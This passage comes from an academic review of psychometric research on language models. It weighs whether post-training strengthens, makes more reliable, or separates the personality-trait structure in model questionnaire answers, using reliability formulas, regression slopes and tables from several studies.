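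Han and colleagues also tested whether the links hold when a model is given a persona. If tuned models relate traits as people do, an instruction to show strong self-regulation should also make the answers more conscientious and less neurotic. They gave such instructions to 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used the six trait scores in a logistic regression to predict whether a model had received the persona. Conscientiousness had a large positive coefficient (4.2 to 4.8, depending on the prompting method), but agreeableness (−1.1 to −1.8) and openness (−2.2 to −2.8) had negative ones. They conclude that the persona reduced agreeableness and openness, which would depart from the earlier pattern.

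Each coefficient is estimated with the other five scores held constant, so that conclusion does not follow. If the persona raised every score but raised conscientiousness most, openness could still get a negative coefficient. Showing that the persona lowered openness would require comparing average openness scores with and without the persona. The persona results therefore do little to weaken the view that post-training strengthens human-like correlations between traits.

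The weak match between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour is a bigger problem for calling the trait links human-like. Han and colleagues gave the same 12 models tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tuned models may therefore describe themselves coherently without behaving accordingly. But Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits like the Big Five predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people, so this is a demanding test.

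### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer as particular people. The data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, with 114 items and 16 subscales in total. The questionnaires covered empathy, emotions, peace of mind, the Big Five, life satisfaction, loneliness, and whether people see themselves as independent or connected to others.

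For each student, the researchers put the answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer the other six as that person would. They requested each item separately and took the permitted rating with the highest probability as the model's answer. They repeated this with each of the seven questionnaires in turn. In one round, for example, a model predicted a student's life satisfaction from the student's loneliness answers.

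Hsu and colleagues then correlated the predicted scores with the students' real scores on the questionnaire in the prompt. If the model predicts low life satisfaction for lonely students and high life satisfaction for the others, the correlation is strongly negative. They could compare this correlation with the one between the students' real scores on both scales. Repeating this for all subscales gives a 16-by-16 matrix for the model and another for the students.

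They used two measures to compare the matrices. The first, alignment, is the correlation between corresponding entries. It is high if the model's strongest positive and negative correlations are in the same places as the students'. The second is the slope $b$ of a regression of the model's correlations on the human ones:

$$r^{\text{model}}_{ij} = a + b\,r^{\text{human}}_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two subscales, $a$ is the intercept and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 1, pairs of subscales that correlate at .20 and .40 in humans would typically correlate at the same values in the model. With a slope of 1.5, they would typically correlate at .30 and .60, so the pattern would be the same but stronger.

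The 14 models were seven pairs, each a base model and its tuned version, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All 14 received identical raw text, without the special formatting that tuned models normally get, so differences within a pair cannot come from different prompts. The slope rose from 1.00 before tuning to 1.35 after for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 1.28 to 1.53 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across all seven pairs, the average increase was 0.22 (p = .011).

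This is better evidence than the regressions on self-regulation. Each correlation is based on hundreds of people, whose real answers allow a direct comparison with humans, and the slope covers many relations at once. The pattern also stayed recognisably human, with alignment reaching .81 in the tuned Qwen 14B model. That model's slope stayed well above 1 when Hsu and colleagues varied the prompt wording and the scoring for 50 students.

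But the study provides little evidence about the factor structure of the Big Five. The slope uses only the 102 correlations between different questionnaires, so it excludes the ten correlations among the Big Five, which all come from one questionnaire. That questionnaire has just two items per trait, and Cronbach's alpha for four of the traits was only .30 to .60 among the students. The models were also predicting other people's answers, so the results describe which characteristics a model predicts will occur together in a person. This may differ from how the model's own questionnaire answers vary.

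### Why a slope above 1 is hard to interpret

Part of the exaggeration may come from the design. A student's life satisfaction depends on many things besides loneliness, such as health and money. The model sees only the loneliness answers, so its prediction can contain none of these other influences. An ideal linear predictor shows how much this can matter. If loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −.50 in the data, the best prediction of standardised life satisfaction $y$ from standardised loneliness $x$ is

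$$\hat{y} = -0.50\,x$$

The predicted scores correlate at exactly −1 with loneliness, even though the predictor has learned the true relation perfectly. Real models produce less extreme correlations, partly because they must answer individual items in whole numbers. Still, a slope above 1 could mean that a model's answers depend more consistently on the information in the prompt than a real person's would, rather than that the model overestimates how closely two traits are linked in people.

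The base Llama model's slope of 1.00 is equally ambiguous. The model might have learned relations exactly as strong as those in humans, or it might use the prompt less consistently, so that irrelevant variation lowers its correlations to about the human level.

Tuned models might also have higher slopes because of the prompt's wording. The prompt instructed the model to answer as the person would, "maintaining consistency with this psychological profile". Tuning trains models to follow such instructions, so tuned models may have followed this one more closely than base models did, even though both saw the same prompt. Researchers could test this by removing the request for consistency and seeing whether the difference between base and tuned models shrinks.

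A more familiar explanation is that random error in the students' scores lowers the human correlations. But slopes in models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed between 1.19 and 1.39 after a correction based on the reliability of the seven questionnaires (the next section examines this correction).

The intercepts show a second distortion that the slopes do not capture. They were mostly positive, with a median of .10, so the models tended to produce weak positive correlations between subscales that were unrelated in the students. With that intercept and a slope of 1.5, a human correlation of .30 becomes .55, while one of −.30 becomes −.35, so positive correlations would grow much more than negative ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest acquiescence as one possible cause, but they did not test this.

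### What happens inside the models

Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They wanted to know whether base models already contain the information that tuned models express in their answers.

Their first method used probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict something from activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before a model answered an item, then trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the student's real answer to that item. They tested this probe on students left out of the training. They then turned its predictions into subscale scores and calculated a matrix and slope as before.

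The second method looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to each of the 16 subscales. To find one for loneliness, the researchers wrote profiles with the highest possible loneliness answers and others with the lowest, and filled in all the other items at random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions as each person, for instance about how they spend a weekend. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions:

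$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_k^{\text{high}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_k^{\text{low}}$$

If two such contrastive directions are similar, raising one characteristic changes the activations in much the same way as raising the other. Hsu and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of directions and compared the resulting matrix with the matrix of human correlations. The comparison gives a Mantel r, the correlation between corresponding entries of the two matrices. They obtained its p-value by repeatedly shuffling the subscale labels in one matrix.

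The two methods gave quite different pictures of the same pairs:

| | Llama 8B base | Llama 8B tuned | Qwen 14B base | Qwen 14B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model's answers | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Slope of the probe's predictions | 1.63 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| Mantel r of the contrastive directions | −.06 | .37 | .13 | .66 |

The probe slopes barely differ between base and tuned models, which suggests that tuning mainly changes how a model uses information it already has. But a probe can also find relations that the model does not use. The activations contain information about the answers in the prompt, and the probe learns from the students' real answers to the other questionnaires. It could therefore learn that lonely students are less satisfied, even if the model does not use that relation. The results for the smallest model make this explanation plausible. The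 tuned Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a slope of only 0.52 in its answers, but its probe slope was 1.47.

The probe slopes are also too high in absolute terms. Hsu and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on artificial activations created from the human correlation matrix, for which the correct slope was 1. The recovered slope was close to 1 when the activations contained little noise but rose to about 1.5 when they were very noisy. The penalty probably makes a probe rely on the same few strong signals for many items, which makes its predictions too similar to each other. Subtracting an estimate of this inflation left slopes between −0.09 and 0.66, depending on the model. These adjusted values are approximate because the estimate used a measure of noise from the contrastive directions.

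The change is much larger for the contrastive directions. All seven base models had a Mantel r of at most .14, while the three largest tuned models reached .37, .42 and .66. Similar item wording did not explain the match. The researchers chose each model's layer after seeing the results. With a fixed rule, the value fell from .66 to .51 for Qwen 14B and from .42 to .29 for Qwen 7B, both still well above the base models' values.

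It is less certain that base models lack this structure. The method uses activations from text that the model writes, so it depends on the model staying in character. A base model may drift from the profile or continue the prompt differently, which would blur the directions even if the model represented the traits well. Results from small models are also hard to interpret because their directions were unreliable. Tuned models below 7 billion parameters had higher slopes in their answers than their base models, but their directions matched hardly any better.

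A probe shows that information can be extracted from the activations, and contrastive directions show that profiles change the activations in an organised way, but neither method shows that these directions cause a model's answers. To test causation, the researchers would have to change the activations along one of these directions while the model predicts one questionnaire from another, and see whether the correlations change as expected.

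Hsu and colleagues ran a related but weaker test, steering, in which they added directions to the activations of the tuned Llama 8B model and measured which questionnaire answers changed. With directions from a regression on the students' scores, the changes modestly resembled the human correlations (r = .28, p = .009). With contrastive directions, the resemblance was weaker and not significant (r = .14, p = .216). Neither test used the task in which the slopes had increased.

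The base Qwen 14B model is a counterexample to a simple causal explanation. It had a slope of 1.28 but a Mantel r of only .13, so a model can exaggerate human correlations without a clear match in its directions. Across all 14 models, however, those with a better match tended to have higher slopes (r = .68). The relation was strong among tuned models (.90) and weak among base models (.17), but with seven models in each group the difference was not significant (p = .064). Hsu and colleagues concluded in an earlier abstract that models encode representations aligned with psychological constructs, but the full paper leaves open whether the directions play any part in the answers.

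Hsu and colleagues suggest that tuning may organise activations in a human-like way because human preferences and consistent roles in the tuning data bring together trait information that the base model already had. They did not test this explanation.

### Whether stronger correlations are more human-like

Strengthening a model's correlations makes them more human-like only if they were weaker than human ones to begin with. The four smallest tuned models that Hsu and colleagues list had slopes of 0.52 to 0.85. If their base models had even lower slopes, as the average increase suggests, tuning moved them closer to the human level. In the larger pairs, tuning moved the models away from that level. Llama 8B matched it before tuning and exceeded it afterwards, and Qwen 14B started above it and rose further.

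To see how much two groups of people differ by this measure, Hsu and colleagues repeatedly split the 272 students into random halves and compared them. The base Llama model's slope was within the range of these human comparisons, and the base Qwen model's was near the upper edge. But both models had lower alignment than most pairs of halves, so even a model with the right overall strength reproduced the detailed pattern less well than another sample of students usually would. Across nine models, including small ones, correlations between subscales from different questionnaires were off by an average of .28.

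Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion, which they put in their title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, in a dataset called Psych-201. The experiments cover decisions about risk, learning from rewards, memory, language and many other topics. For each response, the researchers gave a model the earlier part of the transcript and measured how probable it considered what the person actually did. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

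$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n)$$

Here $p(y_n)$ is the probability that the model assigned to the person's $n$-th response. A lower sum is better. A response with a probability of .40 adds 0.9 to the sum, while one with a probability of .04 adds 3.2, so the sum rises sharply when a model assigns high probability to a response the person did not give.

Base models fitted human responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average difference was small by the usual standards, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The tuned models' most probable answers also matched people's choices less often, which would not happen if the models were only giving too much probability to the right answers. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't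 explain the worse fit.

These findings do not contradict those of Hsu and colleagues, because a model can link traits more strongly and still be worse at predicting individual responses. Suppose a tuned model predicts that every lonely person is dissatisfied with life. Its correlations will be strong and have the right sign, but it will give a low probability to the answers of the many lonely people who are fairly satisfied. A model can therefore score as less human-like on this measure because it exaggerates a real human pattern. Binz and colleagues did not measure correlations between traits, so their results cannot show that this happens with personality questionnaires.

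They also tested whether including personal information in the prompt (age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available) helps a model predict what someone does. This information made almost no difference in either base or tuned models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model may therefore connect one questionnaire to another plausibly without predicting a particular person's decisions any better. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between models' own questionnaire answers and their behaviour.

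Post-training does not have to make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted responses in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than the same model did before fine-tuning. The effect of post-training seems to depend on what developers train for, and most train for helpful or correct answers.

The effect of post-training may also depend on model generation. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the disadvantage relative to base models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Hsu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, where the disadvantage was very small, and Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5 for two of their six pairs. Newer pairs could show a larger increase in trait correlations, or a less human pattern, than either study found.

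## The view that post-training mainly makes answers more reliable

On this view, a base model's answers already contain a trait structure, but they are too inconsistent for a factor analysis to find it. The model may react to small differences in wording, or give a different rating each time. A tuned model follows the instruction to rate the statement, so its answers depend more on what the statement says and less on wording or chance. Measured correlations between traits could therefore grow after post-training even if the underlying relationships stayed the same.

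### How noise shrinks correlations

Classical test theory treats each score as the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$. The true score is only the consistent part of the measurement, the part that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions. It need not reflect a real personality. For two traits,

$$X = T_X + E_X, \qquad Y = T_Y + E_Y$$

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between the two:

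$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \text{Cov}(T_X,T_Y) = r_{\text{true}}\,\sigma_{T_X}\sigma_{T_Y}$$

The observed correlation is this covariance divided by $\sigma_X\sigma_Y$. The reliability $\rho_X$ is the share of the variance of $X$ that comes from true scores, so $\sigma_{T_X}/\sigma_X = \sqrt{\rho_X}$, and the same holds for $Y$. This gives the attenuation formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

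Suppose the true correlation between two traits is .60. If both scales have a reliability of .50, the observed correlation is .60 × .50 = .30. If both have a reliability of .90, it is .60 × .90 = .54.

The change also affects factor analysis. When five scales all correlate at $r$, the first eigenvalue is $1 + 4r$ and the other four are $1 - r$. Here the first eigenvalue rises from 2.2 to 3.16, or from 44% to 63% of the total variance. A researcher might conclude that post-training had created a stronger general factor, although the true correlations stayed at .60.

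Noise in a predictor flattens regression slopes too. With a single predictor, the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by the predictor's reliability, so raising reliability from .50 to .90 would make the slope 1.8 times as steep. When Han and colleagues predicted self-regulation from the Big Five, the coefficients for conscientiousness and agreeableness were 1.6 and 1.7 times as large in the tuned models as in the base models. Better reliability could explain both increases, though the effect is harder to calculate with five correlated predictors.

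### Reliability before and after tuning

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), provides the best-known evidence for a large rise in reliability. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers tested 18 models, including six base models that each have a tuned version of the same size. They must have added some models after the first preprint, because the set includes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

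To make the answers vary, they combined 50 short biographies with five introductory phrases (such as "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the rating scale. This gave 1,250 prompts for every item, and so 1,250 rows of answers per model. The biographies mostly mention hobbies, work and family. Each model answered the BFI, the IPIP-NEO (a Big Five inventory with 60 items per trait) and several tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. Each prompt contained only one item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

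The table shows the six pairs of base and tuned models, with the base value before the arrow. The alphas are for the IPIP-NEO conscientiousness scale. The same-trait column gives the average correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait. The last column gives the average absolute correlation between one inventory's score for a trait and the other's score for a different trait.

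| Base model → tuned model | Alpha, conscientiousness | Same-trait correlation | Different-trait correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B → Flan-PaLM 62B | −.55 → .96 | .05 → .87 | .29 → .46 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | .05 → .84 | −.01 → .59 | .02 → .44 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | .07 → .93 | −.01 → .82 | .03 → .54 |
| Llama 2 70B → Chat | .07 → .93 | .00 → .80 | .03 → .39 |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | .10 → .53 | .03 → .28 | .04 → .20 |
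| Mixtral 8x7B → Instruct | .12 → .93 | .04 → .80 | .03 → .40 |

Alpha rises in every pair. Five of the six base models score close to zero, as do randomly generated answers in *The Personality Trap* (2026). Reliability increased with model size in the tuned versions of PaLM and Llama 2, but not in the base Llama 2 models.

The high alphas partly reflect the length of the scales. As *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out, alpha for a fixed number of items depends only on how strongly the items correlate on average. For standardised items with an average correlation $\bar r$, it is

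$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Llama 2-Chat 7B has an alpha of .84, but with 60 items that requires an average correlation of only about .08 between items, so its individual answers could still be very noisy.

### High omega with negative alpha

PaLM 62B is an exception. Its alphas ranged from −.55 for conscientiousness to .67 for agreeableness, but its McDonald's omega was above .99 for all five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues describe its answers as highly inconsistent but say they appeared to form a distinct factor for each trait.

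A third measure, Guttman's lambda-6, helps to explain this. It depends on how well the other items on a scale predict each item. If $e_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ that the others fail to predict and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total score, then

$$\lambda_6 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

Combining lambda-6 with alpha gives the unpredictable share of the item variance:

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = \frac{1-\lambda_6}{1-\alpha\,(k-1)/k}$$

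For conscientiousness in PaLM 62B, lambda-6 was .93, so only about 5% of the variance in the answers cannot be predicted from the other answers. In Llama 2 7B, lambda-6 was .09 and the unpredictable share is about 96%. The remaining 4% is no more than 59 unrelated predictors would explain by chance in 1,250 rows, so Llama 2 7B's answers look like random noise. PaLM 62B's answers are almost completely predictable from one another, so random error cannot be the reason for its low alphas.

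Alpha can be low or negative when items correlate strongly but in opposite directions. Suppose one factor explains 90% of the variance of each of 60 standardised items, with 33 items loading positively and 27 negatively. The positive and negative loadings mostly cancel out in the total score, whose variance is $0.9 \times (33-27)^2 + 60 \times 0.1 = 38.4$. The item variances add up to 60, so alpha is −.57. With 37 positive and 23 negative loadings, alpha would be .68. The answers are equally predictable in both examples, but the two alphas are close to PaLM 62B's lowest and highest values.

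Omega is .998 in both cases if the software first reverses the negatively loading items. With the original signs, it would be only .84 in the first case. The published values therefore suggest that the calculation ignored the direction of the items or counted several factors together. This can't be checked against the formula that Serapio-García and colleagues print for omega, because that formula includes the correlation between a total score and its standardised version, which is always 1 and leads to a division by zero. The published values must come from a different calculation.

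Contreras describes a similar mismatch in an earlier version of his analysis. He calculated reliability after aligning the items, but calculated the factor scores by averaging the unaligned items. For Guardedness, the resulting score correlated at −.42 with the correct one. A reliability coefficient applies to a score only if both are calculated with the items in the same direction.

Forgetting to recode reverse items would also lower alpha, and Kocielnik and colleagues warn that such values are not interpretable. But Flan-PaLM 62B's alphas were all .84 or higher, so a general scoring error is unlikely. The BFI results suggest another explanation. For each trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of PaLM 62B's scores were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 prompts led to the same score. Perhaps the model gave every item the same low rating under four of the five rating-scale wordings,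 and a high one under the fifth. The raw ratings would then correlate perfectly across items, but after recoding, the reverse-keyed items would correlate negatively with the others (the section on response bias explains how keying changes alpha).

That would produce a nearly perfect factor that has nothing to do with personality and is the same for all five traits. Researchers cannot detect this overlap with omega, because they calculate omega for each scale separately. PaLM 62B's scores on the two inventories correlated more strongly for different traits (.29) than for the same trait (.05), which is evidence against five distinct factors.

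Omega also seems to overstate the reliability of random answers. It was between .20 and .47 for the Llama 2 base models, even though their answers to one item hardly predicted their answers to others. A high omega in a base model is therefore weak evidence of a hidden trait structure unless the items also load in the expected directions and a second inventory gives similar scores.

The contrast between PaLM 62B and the other base models may partly come from a difference in scoring method. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted ratings for the PaLM models but used constrained decoding for all the others. If that decoding involved random sampling, it would have added noise that was absent from the PaLM scores.

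### A factor analysis with five factors fixed in advance

Serapio-García and colleagues also ran an exploratory factor analysis of the IPIP-NEO answers, but they treat this analysis with great caution. They first checked whether each model's items correlated enough to be worth analysing, and 13 of the 18 models passed. Only 12 of the 18 are tuned, so at least one base model must have passed.

The researchers set the number of factors at five, so the analysis cannot show how many there are. They then used an equamax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread the explained variance evenly across them, so a general factor would be hard to recognise. They named each factor after the trait whose items had the largest sum of loadings above .30, and counted how many items loaded on the factor for their own trait.

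More than 72% of the items matched the factor for their intended trait in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable answers reveal the five human traits, because its alphas were as high as .93. The factors also did not always match the ordinary trait scores. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the extraversion factor correlated at only .19 with the extraversion scale.

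Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on factor analysis. They were using existing tests, not developing a new one. They had also reused the same 50 biographies with different instructions, so the rows of data did not vary randomly as individual people do. The most important reason, in their view, is that they scored each trait as the average of its items, and they considered evidence from reliability and from other tests enough to justify this.

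The objection about reused biographies is the most persuasive, but it applies equally to the alphas and correlations in the table, which come from the same 1,250 rows. The argument from scoring is weaker when applied to factor structure, because a scale's average can correlate well with another test even if its items measure more than one thing.

### The prediction of equal corrected correlations

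Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$ corrects it for attenuation. If post-training only reduces random error, the corrected correlations should be the same in both models of a pair:

$$\frac{r^{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X^{\text{base}}\,\rho_Y^{\text{base}}}} = \frac{r^{\text{tuned}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X^{\text{tuned}}\,\rho_Y^{\text{tuned}}}}$$

In the earlier example, the corrected correlation is .60 in both models (.30/.50 and .54/.90). A higher corrected correlation in the tuned model would instead favour the merging or strengthening view, and a lower one would suggest that post-training separates the traits.

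The six pairs cannot provide this test. If two scales both have a reliability of .04, as in Llama 2 7B, the correction multiplies their correlation and its standard error by 25. With 1,250 independent rows, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .03, which the correction would raise to about .7. For scales with negative alphas, as in PaLM 62B, the correction makes no sense.

If the two inventories measure the same traits, random error shrinks their same-trait and different-trait correlations by about the same factor. Dividing the different-trait correlation by the same-trait one then cancels the error and gives a rough estimate of how closely the traits are related. Among the tuned models, this ratio falls as size increases, from .75 to .66 and .49 for Llama 2-Chat, and from .67 at 8 billion parameters to .53 at 62 billion and .43 at 540 billion for Flan-PaLM. Larger tuned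 models thus seem to distinguish the traits better, even after allowing for their greater reliability. Differences between models are therefore not always just differences in noise, although this comparison concerns size, not post-training.

Hsu and colleagues instead used the attenuation formula to correct the human correlations they compared their models with. For example, if both scales have a reliability of .80, a human correlation of .30 becomes .375, so a model correlation of .45 is 1.2 times the human value rather than 1.5 times. The slopes of their larger models stayed above 1 after this correction, whereas an earlier study by Liu and colleagues had found corrected slopes near 1.

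This correction treats each of the seven questionnaires as a single scale, which leaves just 21 pairs, too few for Hsu and colleagues to use in their main analysis. More importantly, it removes noise only from the human correlations, so it cannot show whether the tuned models' higher slopes come from less noise in their own answers. The probes in the same study support the measurement view more, because they gave similar slopes for base and tuned models whose answers differed. Coarse answers could contribute to that difference. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the probes' predictions to whole ratings, the average slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71.

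### Base models with more consistent answers

A fair test of this view requires base models whose answers are noisy but not random. Reliability depends on how much the true scores vary as well as on the amount of error. A biography about gardening and pie-baking contains little information about neuroticism, so the true neuroticism scores may vary very little across such biographies. More informative prompts could raise a base model's reliability without any post-training.

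*MindShift* (2025) offers some support for this. It used prompts meant to raise or lower scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. The large tuned models shifted in the expected direction in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with about half for random answers, and models without instruction tuning were only about 4% less accurate. Most models also had alphas around .8. But a model can shift its average score correctly and still give noisy answers to individual items, so the similar accuracy does not show that base and tuned models were equally reliable.

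Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues also found a smaller gap in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026). They gave many open-weight base and tuned models two scales developed for language models. On a scale about claiming distress and other experiences that assistants usually deny having, alpha was .62 for base models and .87 for tuned ones. Its items also loaded more weakly in base models (.61 on average, compared with .70). On the other scale, which covers warmth and a sense of meaning, the loadings were nearly equal (.65 and .64). Post-training may therefore make some answers more consistent and leave others unchanged. An alpha of .62 is high enough for a meaningful correction, and the next section discusses the corrected correlations.

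### When shared bias raises reliability

Alpha rises when a response bias, such as a preference for desirable answers, affects all the items more strongly, so a rise in alpha does not prove that a model's answers measure each trait better. The invented example below has two unrelated traits with ten items each, all recoded so that a high rating is desirable. The first three rows show the sources of each item's variance.

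| | Base model | Tuned model with less noise | Tuned model with more shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | .05 | .30 | .05 |
| Shared bias | .00 | .00 | .25 |
| Random error | .95 | .70 | .70 |
| Cronbach's alpha | .34 | .81 | .81 |
| Observed intertrait correlation | .00 | .00 | .68 |
| Corrected intertrait correlation | .00 | .00 | .83 |

Alpha is the same in both tuned models, but only one gives a better measure of the traits than the base model does. The corrected correlation shows the difference here because the bias is new. It would not do so if the base model already had the same bias in a noisier form, because the correction removes only random error and treats a consistent bias as part of the true score. For example, if the base model's trait, bias and error shares were .01, .05 and .94, its corrected correlation would also be .83. The corrected correlations would then be equal,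 as predicted, even though post-training had mostly made a bias easier to measure.

A bias shared by all items could well explain some of the rise in reliability. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models gave more desirable answers than their base versions, and the table of six pairs shows much higher correlations between different traits after tuning. But a shared bias should raise same-trait and different-trait correlations by about the same amount. After tuning, same-trait correlations were higher than different-trait ones in every pair, by about .4 in Flan-PaLM 62B but by less than .1 in Mistral 7B Instruct. At least in the larger models, post-training also seems to have made the answers depend more on the particular trait.

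## The view that post-training separates dimensions that base models fuse

Base models might differ mainly along one broad dimension, which post-training then splits into parts that vary separately. The evidence for this view comes from items about inner experience, such as distress, happiness and a sense of meaning. The items come from many questionnaires, including Big Five inventories, but the resulting scales do not correspond to the Big Five traits.

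### One dominant dimension in 50 models

The work began with tuned models only. *The Pinocchio Dimension* (Plisiecki, Siudaj et al., 2026) tested 50 models from 16 providers with 45 psychological questionnaires on personality, emotional problems, moral values, mindfulness and many other topics. It presented one item at a time, without giving the model a persona.

Plisiecki and colleagues analysed each questionnaire separately and kept only each model's score on the questionnaire's first factor. They then ran a principal components analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. Models that scored high on the first component tended to agree that they had overwhelming emotions, vivid mental images and bodily sensations. The researchers call this component the Pinocchio Axis, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy.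 They interpret it as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experiences.

The same models gave much more similar answers when told to answer as a typical human would. The typical variance of an item across models fell by about 61%. This fits the idea that the models encode similar knowledge of people but differ in their self-descriptions, although an instruction to answer like an average person could make answers more uniform on any subject.

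The 47.1% figure makes the answers look more one-dimensional than they are, because the researchers had already reduced every questionnaire to one score. In a later analysis of the individual answers, the first component explained 19.2% of the variance and the second 8.4%.

The low end of the axis is harder to interpret. Plisiecki and colleagues describe it as outward reactivity, based on items such as "I often act on the spur of the moment." But some questionnaires number their answers in reverse. In the Psychological Well-Being Scales, 1 means strong agreement, so a negative correlation between the axis and an item about loneliness means that high-scoring models agreed with the item more. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure motivation and impulsivity, and the standard form of that questionnaire also uses 1 for "very true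 for me". If the researchers used that form, much of the low end could be an artefact of the numbering. Reversing a whole questionnaire would not change the ranking of the models.

A revised version of the paper, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also weakens the original interpretation. Three psychology students rated the content of 300 items, including how much each item concerned inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray a person. In a regression on all the ratings, items about inner life correlated more positively with the axis (standardised coefficient .23), but desirable items correlated more negatively (−.41). High-scoring models therefore seem to agree with unflattering statements as well as claims of inner experience, though the numbering problem may affect these coefficients too.

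Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the differences between models, because closely related models can score very differently. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro differed by nearly 12 units on an axis where the 50 models span about 19. Architecture is therefore an unlikely explanation, but only a comparison with base models can show what post-training changed.

### Separate scales for distress and warmth

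In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, the July 2026 study discussed earlier, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers. They removed duplicate items and recoded the rest so that a high number always meant agreement. When they split the 50 models randomly in half, the first three components had average congruences of .77, .48 and .21 between the halves. The .48 is weak evidence for a second dimension. The second component's congruence rose to .68 when they compared all 50 models under two different prompts, so the small number of models in each half may partly explain the lower value.

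They rotated the two components to obtain two nearly uncorrelated axes (r = .13), then built a scale for each. The resulting questionnaire, the *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, has 24 items per scale:

- Scale A covers distress, loss of control and personal flaws. Its items include "My heart pounds or races" and "I tend to be lazy."
- Scale B covers warmth, imagination and meaning. Its items include "Even little things can make me happy" and "I know clearly what gives my life meaning."

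Scores run from 0 to 1, and each scale has four reverse-keyed items. Models with the same score on A can differ on B. In the development sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both scored .09 on A, so their answers described almost no distress or flaws, but Gemini scored .86 on B and GPT-5.4 Pro scored .48.

On this view, post-training affects scales A and B through different processes. In persona installation, the model learns to describe itself as warm, engaged and content, which raises B. In attribution gating, it learns not to claim distress or other experiences that a developer might consider unsafe for an assistant to claim, which lowers A. Developers could do a lot of one and little of the other, so A and B should become less closely related after post-training.

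### Base models and tuned models analysed separately

To test this, the researchers gave the inventory to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations: 82 base models, 101 released tuned models and 23 intermediate versions from post-training. Each model answered each item once at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers used constrained decoding for the base models, which otherwise often failed to give a usable rating. They excluded 23 tuned models with fewer than 18 valid answers out of 24 on either scale. This left 82 base models and 101 tuned models (including intermediate versions), with 67 base-tuned pairs among them.

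They grouped the items by topic, such as bodily anxiety or a sense of meaning, averaged each group and analysed the averages. In the tuned models, two factors closely matched those in the whole sample, with congruences of .98 and .96. In the base models, the topics from A and B shared a single general factor instead of forming separate ones, with loadings of .81 for A and .84 for B.

The researchers do not report a direct comparison of one-factor and two-factor models in the base models alone. In the whole sample, a two-factor model fitted somewhat better than a one-factor model (CFI .90 compared with .87), but its factors correlated at .83. Average differences between base and tuned models also affect that comparison. The evidence for one factor in base models therefore comes from the exploratory analysis and the correlation between the two scales.

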